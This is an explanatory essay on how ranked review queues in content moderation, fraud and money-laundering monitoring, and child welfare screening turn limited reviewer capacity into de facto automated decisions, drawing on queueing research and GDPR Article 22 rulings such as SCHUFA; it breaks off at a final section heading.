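# When reviewers see only the top of a ranked queue: how limited review capacity turns rank into a decision

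## How a ranked queue and a limit on reviews divide cases

A ranked queue is a list of cases that a computer model has scored and that human reviewers work through from the highest score down. Social media platforms keep such queues for posts that users report, and banks keep them for payments and accounts that look suspicious. Child welfare agencies use similar scores when they decide which families to investigate. These organisations receive more cases than their staff can examine, so a case's position in the queue largely determines whether anyone reviews it. Cases too far down the list get no review, but they still have an outcome. The post stays up, the payment stands, or the bank closes the alert.

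### The mechanism, with numbers

When a case arrives, such as a user's report that a post is threatening, a model (a program fitted to past cases) uses the available information to give it a score. The score is a single number that represents how likely the post is to break the rules, how much harm it might do, or a mixture of the two, and it determines the case's rank in the queue. Reviewers decide cases in order from rank 1 until their shift ends. Review capacity is the number of cases they can examine in a given period. The capacity cutoff is the rank at which they run out of time, and cases below it receive the default outcome, which is whatever happens when nobody reviews a case.

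Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, state the rule formally for card payments. It ranks the day's transactions by estimated probability of fraud and raises an alert for each one whose rank *r(x)* satisfies *r(x)* ≤ *k*, where *k* is the largest number that investigators can check. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, because real systems raise alerts while payments are still coming in. Under this rule, a payment's score matters only relative to the scores of that day's other payments, and the cutoff depends only on how many transactions investigators can check.

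In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000 reports a day, 50 of them about harmful posts, and its staff can review 100. A model ranks the reports, and the top 100 include 30 of the harmful posts, whereas 100 reports drawn at random would include about 5. Reviewers judge 90% of those 30 correctly, so they catch 27 and let 3 through. Nobody reviews the other 20 harmful posts because they rank below the top 100.

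The platform misses 23 harmful posts, of which reviewers wrongly cleared only 3 and never saw the other 20. Infallible reviewers would catch 3 more posts that day. Doubling the number of ordinary reviewers would extend review to rank 200. If the top 200 posts include 40 harmful ones, those reviewers would catch 36, or 9 more than before.

That comparison depends on reviewers judging 90% of harmful posts correctly. If that share is *a*, perfect reviewers would add 30 × (1 − *a*) catches and doubled staff would add 10 × *a*. These gains are equal when *a* is 75%, and accuracy in some review work may well be lower. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, an analyst has a 0.85 chance of refusing a fraudulent payment when a thief has taken over the account, but only 0.55 when a swindler has talked the victim into paying. Both figures are assumptions rather than measurements.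 At 0.55, perfect reviewers would add 13 or 14 catches in the example, while doubled staff would add only 5 or 6.

Recall at capacity is the share of all truly harmful cases that fall within the reviewed part of the queue. In the example, it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. It depends on both the ranking and the staffing, and even perfect reviewers could not catch a larger share. Fraud researchers use similar measures. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) sets an "alert budget" of the highest-scoring 0.1% to 5% of transactions and reports the share of fraudulent dollars that falls within it. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour and McKinney, 2026) instead reports precision, the proportion of the top *K* cases that are illicit. In the example, precision is 30 out of 100, and it would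 stay at 30% whether 20 or 2,000 harmful posts lay below the cutoff.

Recall at capacity can also be far lower than 60%. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) converts a model's alerts into working hours, assuming 20 minutes per alert. About 255 alerts a day would occupy 12 to 14 analysts, and recall at that workload is roughly 3.8%. The older rule-based system would produce about 533,000 alerts a day, more than any team could read.

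### Thresholds stay put, cutoffs move

A capacity cutoff is easy to confuse with a score threshold, which is a fixed score at which a case's treatment changes, whatever the workload. Banks often use two thresholds at once. As *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes the practice, they may approve payments with low scores, block those with high scores and send the ones in between to an analyst. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the same arrangement on social platforms: software removes posts above the upper threshold and keeps posts below the lower one, and people see the middle. (Reviewers there spend their time on the doubtful cases, so the front of a queue need not hold the cases that look worst.)

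Suppose that on the ordinary day the report at rank 100 scored 0.70, so a report scoring 0.75 was reviewed. The next day is an election, and the number of reports doubles to 2,000 with the same mix, 100 of them harmful. The staff still review 100, so the cutoff stays at rank 100, but that now covers the top 5% of reports instead of the top 10%. Because there are twice as many reports at every score, reaching rank 100 now takes the score that earned rank 50 the day before, say 0.80. The report scoring 0.75 now goes unread, even though the post, the model and the platform's rules haven't changed.

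How many harmful posts get through depends on how well the model ranks posts at the very top of the queue. If 20 of the harmful posts ranked in the top 50 on the ordinary day, then the top 100 on election day holds 40. Reviewers catch 36 of those, more than usual, because more of their 100 cases are harmful. But the number of harmful posts that nobody sees triples to 60. A manager who tracked only removals would think the day had gone well. On a quiet day with 500 reports, the same staff review twice the usual share of the queue, and recall at capacity rises to 80%.

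| Day | Reports | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful and reviewed | Caught | Misjudged | Never seen | Recall at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 20 | 60% |
| Ordinary, perfect reviewers | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| Ordinary, double the staff | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 80% |
| Quiet | 500 | 25 | 100 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 80% |
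| Busy | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 40% |

If the platform had used a fixed threshold of 0.70 instead, it would have sent reviewers 200 reports on the busy day, when they had time for 100. The standard would have stayed the same, but the workload would have doubled. A threshold alone does not remove the capacity limit, so 100 reports would have been left over that day. In *PixSim*, the alert threshold produces enough work for five analysts. The normal team is six, but one scenario cuts it to three. Analysts take alerts in order of arrival, and an alert still unsettled at the end of the run counts as expired if the time for acting on it has passed. An alert can therefore expire because analysts don't get to it in time, much as a case in a ranked queue can go unreviewed because it ranks too low.

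Lykouris and Weng propose a rule without a fixed threshold. For each post, they estimate the harm of trusting the model's verdict over the period in which people will view the post, and they send it to a reviewer only if that harm outweighs the delay the review would cause. They gauge the delay by the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold rises as the line grows. In their simulations, where staffing alternated between high and low, this rule did much better than policies that didn't account for the line. A moving cutoff can therefore be the sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but it leaves no fixed standard that anyone could tell users about in advance.

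The cutoff depends on staffing as well as workload. According to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, Meta began closing content reviews automatically in early 2020, as the pandemic took hold, to reduce its human reviewers' workload.

### Posts, bank alerts and hotline calls

On Facebook, a user's report or a flag from an automatic classifier creates a "job". Facebook researchers Makhijani, Shah and colleagues explain in *QUEST* (2021) that jobs wait in priority queues, and a free reviewer receives the top job that matches their skills, such as language. Facebook used to review reports in order of arrival, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta (2024) names three main ranking factors: how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Waiting time can also count. One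 formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested adds to a job's predicted urgency a term that grows the longer the job waits. Without that term, a report with low predicted urgency would stay at the bottom for good. They also warn that a whole queue can go unreviewed if its reviewers are qualified to work on a more important one. Posts stay up by default. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, ruled in *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) on a post from Iraq that mocked a beaten Syrian activist. A user reported the post three times in February 2023. Meta automatically closes any report that no one reviews within 48 hours, and it closed these without review. Meta agreed that the post broke its rules only after the Board took up the case.

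Banks run two kinds of queue, often in separate departments. One is for payment fraud, in which someone uses deception to get money, for example by paying with a stolen card. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control, of which only the last involves people. The card terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and blocking rules refuse the obvious frauds. All other payments are authorised, then scored by further rules and a model, and investigators phone the cardholders behind a small number of the riskiest. A payment stands by default. If the cardholder does not dispute it, the bank eventually counts it as genuine, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note, and adds it to the model's training data under that label.

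Money laundering is the disguising of where criminal money came from, and there is usually no cardholder to notice a strange charge. Fixed rules scan transactions and raise alerts, which investigators then review. A US bank that suspects a crime above certain dollar amounts must send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). Most alerts are false alarms. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Naser Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) found that false alarms made up more than 97% of the alerted accounts in one bank's data. They note that a bank can use a model's scores either to remove low-scoring alerts from the queue or to reorder it. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) studied a European bank that tried both. In one version, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators'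 workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team checked the closed alerts. In the other, capacity planners used the scores to assign the riskiest alerts first. If nobody opens an alert, the bank by default files no SAR.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the guidance that US bank examiners work from, gives a bank 30 days to file once it detects suspicious activity. The 30 days start only when a review has found the transaction suspicious, so an unread alert does not start them. But FFIEC's procedures also tell examiners to verify that staffing is sufficient, and add that the volume of alerts should not be "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

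Child welfare hotlines work differently, because a person considers every call. US agencies receive over 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), and a worker must decide whether to "screen in" each one, which means opening an investigation into the family. The number in any one place is manageable. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports about 15,000 calls a year in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, or some 40 a day. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a visit to a Colorado county where a supervisor sent the most urgent cases straight to investigation and a team discussed most of the others for a minute or two each. Limited capacity at a hotline therefore restricts which families are investigated, whereas a person may never open a reported post or a bank alert.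 If a call is not screened in, the family is usually not investigated but may be offered services.

Because someone looks at every call, any score can be overridden, meaning that a person can depart from its recommendation or default. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how this works in Allegheny County. A high enough score makes investigation the default, and a worker who wants to screen the call out needs a supervisor's approval. When the score is low, the worker can still choose to investigate. The platform's reviewers can likewise override the scores of the 100 reports they open. To override the score of the report at rank 400, they would have to go looking for it, and the queue gives them no reason to do that.

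### Who decided the other 20?

The 20 harmful posts that nobody opened stayed online, and people disagree about who decided that. Some say the reviewers still make the decisions and the model only orders their work, so the 20 are cases they had not reached. Others say the model decided, because with this many staff, ranking a post 400th has the same effect as ruling that it may stay. A third group says the decision belongs to whoever set the staffing at 100 reviews a day, because with a larger budget the reviewers could have reached some of the 20 using the same model. A fourth group says the cutoff is avoidable, because a machine reviewer could read the remaining 900 reports and would then decide the 20.

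## The view that ranking directs scarce attention and people still decide

We can call the first of those answers the triage view, after the way emergency departments sort patients by urgency. Companies that run review queues usually describe them this way. Meta says its reviewers once spent most of their time on posts users had reported. They now concentrate on posts that are severe, spreading fast or hard to interpret, where people tend to judge better than software.

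The volume of posts makes some sorting of this kind necessary. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for April to June 2023. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), which describes the ranking system Meta was then running, reports that Facebook's reviewers examined over 2 million items a day in late 2021. Although these figures come from different years, together they imply roughly one review for every thousand posts and about 130 reviews per reviewer per day. At that pace, Facebook would need 15 million reviewers to read every post.

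### Arrival order is also an order

A platform that refused to rank would still have to give its reviewers posts in some order. Makhijani and colleagues list "first in, first out" as one prioritisation formula, alongside others that use predicted harm, but it works poorly for an overloaded queue. Suppose that reports close automatically after 48 hours, as they did in the case of the Iraqi post, and that staff can review a tenth of them. Reviewers who always took the oldest report would soon be working on reports that were almost 48 hours old, because newer ones would be waiting behind them. Any harmful post they removed would already have been up for nearly two days. They would also find fewer harmful posts, about 5 in every 100 reports instead of 30 in the earlier example.

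Defenders of ranking also argue that low-ranked posts stay up because staff run out of time, not because ranking them low is a decision to leave them up. Most people would have said the same of posts left unread when reviewers worked in order of arrival, and defenders hold that a better order should not change that description. The argument does establish that some posts go unread under any rule. The comparison with order of arrival is weaker, because a score estimates what a post contains, while arrival time has nothing to do with its content.

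Facebook moved away from simpler orderings in stages. Avadhanula and colleagues recount that it first used a separate model for each kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech, and gave each kind a fixed share of reviewers. Those shares could not adapt when the mix of violations changed. In November 2020, Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* reported that Facebook had just begun to sort the review queue with machine learning, which it had previously used mainly to flag and remove blatant violations.

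### What a review is worth

Only posts that score between the two thresholds described earlier enter the queue. This scheme doesn't account for workload, and Lykouris and Weng point out another weakness. It usually relies on a post's average expected harm, which can hide the cases where a reviewer would be most useful.

A platform might have two kinds of post, with harm measured so that negative numbers mean a post is worth keeping. Every post of the first kind has a harm of 0.1. These posts go to reviewers because their average is close to zero, although software could remove them all without a mistake. Among posts of the second kind, nine in ten have a harm of −2 and one in ten has a harm of 8. Software leaves them up because their average of −1 looks safe, but the harmful ones add 0.8 of avoidable harm per post on average. A reviewer who could tell the posts apart would do far more good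 with the second kind. Lykouris and Weng's rule replaces the average with the expected loss from trusting the software, which is 0 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second.

Once posts are in the queue, the platform needs a measure of how much each review would achieve. Makhijani and colleagues call theirs review value: the bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort of carrying it out. It depends on how many people are likely to see the post, how severe the violation is and how long the review takes. The deployed system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe uses a related quantity, Integrity Value:

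Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from sinking to the bottom. If it is 1,000, a post of severity 10 with 50 predicted views is worth 10,500, and a post of severity 1 with 8,000 predicted views is worth 9,000. Without the constant, the values would be 500 and 8,000, and the order would reverse. Someone at Meta therefore has to choose the constant by judging how much a severe post matters when few people will see it.

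Nobody knows how severe a post is until a reviewer has looked at it, so the system must estimate severity from the scores of many classifiers, some of them machine-learning models and others hand-written rules. These scores are not comparable, because 0.8 from a hate speech model may be a stronger warning than 0.8 from a nudity model. The system corrects for this through online calibration, which divides each classifier's scores into bands and learns a multiplier for each band from posts that reviewers have recently judged, counting a harmless post as severity zero.

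If posts that scored 0.8 for hate speech turned out to have an average severity of 4, the multiplier is 5. If posts that scored 0.8 for nudity averaged 1.6, the multiplier is 2. A new post that scores 0.8 for hate speech and 0.85 for nudity gets adjusted scores of 4.0 and 1.7, and the system takes the higher as its estimate of severity. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight. It also adds a margin to any multiplier that rests on few reviews, so that some posts flagged by a little-tested classifier reach reviewers. (Algorithms that balance trying uncertain options against using proven ones are known as bandits, hence the paper's title.)

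Meta used this flexibility after the final of the 2021 European football championship, when people used emojis that were harmless in other contexts to post racist comments about Black players. Its engineers quickly wrote a rule that flagged posts combining those emojis with talk of football. The calibration then adjusted how much the system relied on the new rule, based on reviewers' verdicts.

Meta tested the system in August 2021 against its predecessor, a single model that scored all kinds of violation together. Over twelve days and about 2.1 million reviews, the new system raised total Integrity Value by 13% with the same reviewer capacity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match it, or about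 430 people working 1,800 hours each. This is good evidence that a better ranking finds more harm per hour, but it doesn't cover posts below the cutoff, because total Integrity Value counts only posts that the system sent for review.

LinkedIn reports similar benefits. According to Social Media Today, its ranked queue shortened the average time to catch violations. The same system decides about 10% of queued content without a reviewer, with precision that LinkedIn considers better than a typical reviewer's.

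### Which post goes first

The best order for reviewing posts depends on the value of each review, but also on how much harm each post does while it waits and how long it takes to review. Under the *cµ* rule, a classic result in queueing theory, the reviewer takes the case with the highest product of *c* and *µ*, where *c* is the harm the case does per unit of waiting time and *µ* is the number of such cases one reviewer can finish in that time.

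Suppose a reviewer has a video and a text post to examine, each with a 50% chance of breaking the rules. The video gets 600 views an hour, or 300 expected harmful views, and takes six minutes to review. The text post gets 200 views an hour, or 100 expected harmful views, and takes one minute. Each post is ranked by its expected harmful views per hour multiplied by the number of such reviews that fit in an hour. That gives 300 × 10 = 3,000 for the video and 100 × 60 = 6,000 for the text post, so the text post goes first, even though the video is expected to do three times as much harm per hour. In this order, the two posts collect about 37 expected harmful views before they are reviewed. In the opposite order, they would collect about 42, because the text post would have to wait six minutes for the video's review.

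Avadhanula and colleagues adapt the rule by ranking posts according to how fast their Integrity Value is changing. Makhijani and colleagues explain that the theory behind the rule assumes a steady flow of cases, enough staff to keep up with them, and a known cost of waiting that rises smoothly. Facebook's queues meet none of these conditions, so the rule's mathematical guarantees do not apply, and the company's engineers test changes in a simulator before adopting them.

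One such test simulated a move that managers were considering, of a queue to reviewers in Texas. In the simulation, the share of available time that reviewers spent on cases rose only slightly, from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22. Another test compared two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues. When staff were few, a strict order of importance among the groups produced more review value. With more staff, reserving 40% of the work for the least valuable group and 60% for the other two produced more. The best ranking can therefore depend on how many reviewers are available.

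### Posts whose audience is still unknown

The *cµ* rule ranks posts using the harm they are doing now. An alternative ranks them by all the harm they are expected to do from now on. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that both approaches can waste reviews when nobody yet knows which posts will become popular.

In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of all videos attract no more views, while the other half do 6 units in each of four further periods, for a total of 27 each. A new video therefore looks more urgent than a text post on both present harm (3 against 2) and expected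 total harm (15 against 10). Under both rules, every review goes to a new video, and the text posts, which are never reviewed, together do 10 units of harm per period.

It is better to wait one period before deciding whether to review each new video. If the video starts to spread rapidly, the reviewer examines it next. If not, the reviewer can examine a text post instead. Each video now does 3 units of harm before anyone can act, and half of the text posts still go unreviewed, which adds an average of 5 units of harm per period. The total is 8, a fifth less than before, with the same reviewer and the same information about each post on arrival.

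To turn this into a general rule, Gocmen and colleagues assign a value to a review. The platform can always use a review later if a post becomes popular, so a post's future harm should never count for more than that value. In the example the value is 10, the harm prevented by reviewing a text post. The scores now put the posts in the right order. A video that has already taken off scores 16, which is 6 for the coming period plus future harm capped at 10. A text post scores 10. A new video scores 8, which is 3 for the coming period plus half of 10 for the chance that it takes off.

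The researchers, two of whom work at Meta, tested a simplified version of their rule on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, giving each video a random probability of breaking the rules. Their rule cut views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with ranking by recent views or by predicted future views, both weighted by that probability. It could also match the other rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The savings are simulated, and no platform has reported them from live use, but they support the triage view's practical claim that the same staff prevent more harm when the order improves.

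### Assigning fraud alerts to analysts

Fraud departments must also decide how to assign cases, because analysts differ in skill and each has a limited workload. Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for the general problem of deciding which cases a model should settle and which it should pass to a person. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a public test for this problem, with applications to open a bank account and 50 simulated fraud analysts. Its simplest method works through each batch in order of score. It declines the top 5% automatically, passes the next cases to analysts at random until every analyst's limit is reached, and accepts the rest without anyone seeing them.

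The researchers scored each method by its errors, counting a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongly declined applicant. The model alone scored 918. With analysts from the full mix of simulated types, the simple method scored between 746 and 768, so human review lowered the weighted error score by more than 16%. A more elaborate method, which assigned cases using predictions of each analyst's mistakes, did worse than random assignment in these tests, perhaps because the data contained too few frauds to learn from. It sometimes did better when all the analysts were of a more predictable type.

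Letting analysts review half of each batch instead of a fifth had surprisingly little effect on the score. The triage view would lead us to expect this, because if the ranking is good, reviewers would change little in the additional cases lower down. But the researchers generated the analysts' decisions from a formula, so the result is better evidence about the method than about any actual fraud team.

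A later method from the same group matches cases to people better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) start with alerts that a first model has raised. A second model estimates the chance that each analyst would judge a given alert correctly. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, so that a skilled analyst's limited time goes to the alerts where it makes the most difference. With nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines.

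Alves and colleagues also point out in the 2024 paper that the method might send all the hardest alerts to a very good analyst, who would then make more mistakes and look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly. The method also complicates the claim that the analyst decides. If two analysts would judge the same alert differently, software that chooses between them helps determine the outcome, even though a person makes the final call.

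### An objection from people who improve these queues

Lykouris and Weng want to improve ranked review, but they describe the model's role as larger than the triage view does. When a reviewer becomes free, they write, "the AI model directly determines which posts will be reviewed by humans". Avadhanula and colleagues formalize the same idea in an algorithm that, in its basic form, either marks a post for review or leaves it up without one.

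A defender can reply that choosing which posts people review is different from choosing what happens to those posts. In an emergency department, the nurse who sorts patients does not treat them, and someone with a sprained ankle waits longer but still sees a doctor. Meta's system is partly like this. A post that isn't reviewed at noon stays in the pool and may reach a reviewer in the evening if staff are less busy or its audience has grown.

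Unlike the patient with the sprained ankle, who is eventually seen, most low-ranked posts are never reviewed. Gocmen and colleagues ran their tests with enough reviewers for between 1% and 20% of the posts in the queue, because they consider that range realistic for social media. At least four in five posts therefore left the queue unreviewed when their viewing histories ended.

Defenders of this view can also reply that people made the decision in advance. Staff at the company choose the thresholds, the severity of each kind of violation, the default outcome and which subjects to favour. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a formula that multiplies a post's predicted views by an extra weight if the post seems to concern civic matters, health or COVID. A weight of 4 gave at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those subjects, with a modest loss of coverage overall. Managers, not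 the model, must decide how much loss to accept. Reviewers also have some influence, since their verdicts change the multipliers within minutes.

These are human decisions, but they are about kinds of post. A manager who sets the weight for health content has not considered whether a particular post about a vaccine should stay up. If nobody opens that post, the model's score is the only assessment of it.

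Defenders of the triage view need evidence about the cases that reviewers never reach to answer the objection. They could show that reviewers would have left nearly all of those cases alone. The ranking would then only anticipate what people were going to decide, and it would matter little who had decided. The *FiFAR* result suggests this, but its analysts were simulated, so a real organisation would have to review some of its low-ranked cases to find out. Alternatively, defenders could show that reviewers regularly notice when the ranking is wrong and bring up cases from below the cutoff. If neither is true, people decide only the cases that the model ranks above the cutoff.

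## The view that the cutoff is itself an automated decision

On the second view, software decides what happens to the unread reports when it selects which reports a person will read. That selection is itself a decision, even in an organisation where people make every final ruling. Lawyers have developed most of this argument. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so an organisation that can show it uses a human reviewer may avoid the restriction.

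### A human process with automatic parts

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine what they call multi-stage profiling, in which several steps, some manual and some automatic, together produce the outcome. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. Binns and Veale find five complications in applying the law to such processes, and all five apply to a ranked queue.

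The most relevant point is that a process can have adequate human input overall while some of the people it affects get none. The platform in the earlier example can truthfully say that human reviewers rule on reported posts, but they rule on only 100 of the 1,000 reports it receives each day. An audit of the reviewers' work, however favourable, would cover only those 100.

An early automatic step can also rule out later outcomes, whatever people do afterwards, rather than only influence their decisions. Reviewers may remove any post they open, but with that day's staff, removal was never possible for the report at rank 400. Hildebrandt (2022), reviewing the article for Jotwell, gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay, which a person then uses to make decisions about insurance, housing or credit. That person may rely too heavily on the estimate but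 could in principle ignore it, whereas reviewers cannot ignore the score of a report they never open.

It is also unclear whether the decision happens when the model scores the report, when the reviewers' shift ends, or when the system closes the report after 48 hours. The answer matters to anyone who wants to object, because when the model scores the report, nobody knows yet whether a reviewer will read it.

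It is also unclear whether a decision must cause harm to be significant or only be capable of causing it. Of the 900 unread reports, 20 concern harmful posts. If only actual harm counts, the platform made 20 significant decisions that day and cannot tell which ones. If possible harm counts, it may have made 900 significant decisions.

Attention to the last step also distracts from the steps before it. Hildebrandt thinks this may matter most, because earlier automatic steps shape the choices left to the person who decides last. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can draw up clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic cases. Two years after they wrote this, the EU's highest court ruled on such a case.

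### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including a way to get a human to intervene and to contest the result.

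The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

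The court identified three tests, all of which a case must pass for Article 22 to apply:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and the court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

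The court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself the decision. It reasoned that if the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic of the score that had settled her application, because SCHUFA would not be the one deciding. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

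Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued for much the same reading a few months before the ruling. They contend that a ranking or score can be a decision even if a person makes another one later. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom they quote, defines deciding about someone more narrowly, as taking a stance towards them. Bygrave distinguishes this from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". A capacity cutoff heads off decision making, so it would not be a decision under Bygrave's definition.

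Davis and Schwemer also answer the objection that their reading makes the word "solely" pointless, since the law would apply to processes in which people take part. They reply that Article 22 still would not cover the final human decision. It would cover only the automated step before it, and only if that step has a serious effect of its own. They cite an Amsterdam appeal court that had recently applied the article to automated processing that preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers.

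The SCHUFA test depends on what the recipient does with a score. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score could be a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but only information if a bank weighs it with other evidence. The credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know which kind of bank will receive the score.

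### From a loan refusal to an unread report

The test gives opposite answers above and below the cutoff in the platform's queue. Reviewers open the top 100 reports and catch 27 harmful posts, so a high rank is far from guaranteeing that a post comes down. Below rank 100, every post stays up. The link between score and outcome is tighter there than in the SCHUFA case, where a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

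The queue is easier to classify than the case before the court, which had to decide whether a score counted as a decision when a bank made the final one, because no human makes a final decision on an unread report. But the score alone does not settle the outcome, which makes the queue harder to classify. A report scoring 0.75 reached a reviewer on the ordinary day and went unread on election day. Genicot's problem, in which the same score has a different legal status at two banks, arises here within one company from one day to the next. It would make more sense to treat the closing of the report as the decision, since by then the day's workload and staffing have already affected the outcome.

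The closest real example comes from hiring in Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published its findings on how employers use software that scores job applicants in *Meaningful human involvement* (2026).

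Most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. By the same reasoning, rejecting applicants whom nobody looked at must also be solely automated.

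This is a practical example of what Binns and Veale call partial automation. The ICO says human involvement must reach every candidate, not just those who score highest. An employer who does not want to provide it may let the software decide, but must then apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO also rejects the argument, used by defenders of the triage view, that people made the decision in advance when they designed the system. In its view, design cannot count as involvement in a particular applicant's case because it happens long before anyone assesses that applicant.

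### Whose data, and whose loss

Article 22 protects people from decisions that affect them and are based on automated processing. Under that rule, it matters a great deal that in hiring, the applicant whom the software scores is also the person who loses if nobody reviews the application. In other queues, such as content moderation, the person evaluated and the person harmed may be different.

| Queue | Whom or what the score evaluates | Result if nobody looks | Who may be harmed |
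|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | The applicant | No interview | The applicant |
| Card payments | A payment from the cardholder's account | The payment stands | The cardholder, or the bank if it refunds the money |
| Reported posts | The post, and perhaps its author | The post stays up | The person who reported it or whom it attacks |
| Money laundering alerts | The customer | No report to the authorities | Victims of the underlying crime |
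| Child welfare calls | The family, including the child | Usually no investigation | The child |

The author of a reported post is the person the software is most likely to have profiled, but the author usually gains when nobody reviews the post. The user who reported it has a much weaker claim. That claim would be stronger if the model used how often the user's earlier reports had proved correct. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predictions about a person's reliability, so a low rank would then partly be a judgement on the user. Without that input, the score doesn't assess the user. Someone the post attacks is in a similar position, because the model estimates whether the post breaks the rules, even though the post may contain that person's personal data.

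A legal analysis for Connected by Data, a British campaign group, found that algorithmic harms are even harder to challenge when the people affected are not the ones whose data the software processes. One obstacle is getting evidence. Someone who reports a post and gets no answer cannot tell whether a reviewer considered it, whether the model ranked it too low, or whether it would have been read on a quieter day.

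The cardholder has a better claim. The model scores the cardholder's own payment, and if it ranks a fraudulent payment too low, the cardholder may lose money. But Article 22 allows automated decisions that a law authorises, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example. A child in a European equivalent of the Allegheny County system would also be one of the people evaluated. The difficulty there would be that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a worker considers every call. A lawyer would have to show that workers merely approve low scores, as the hiring manager did with the red candidates.

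Courts have also considered harm to people whom a system singles out for attention. SyRI was a Dutch government system that searched combined records for signs of welfare fraud and submitted risk reports on the people it picked out. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court accepted that a risk report significantly affected its subject, although it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22, because it could judge the legislation under the right to private life instead. The ruling supports the idea that directing official attention at someone is consequential in itself, but it does not establish that withholding attention is a decision about the person who wanted it.

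People may not know that software directed reviewers' attention to them. Legal Action Group describes a UK Home Office tool that sorts planned marriages for possible investigation. Staff must review every case marked red before deciding whether to investigate. A couple may receive a letter about the investigation without learning that the tool was involved. A couple whom the tool passes over has no reason to complain, unlike a user whose report is passed over.

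### The rules in late 2026

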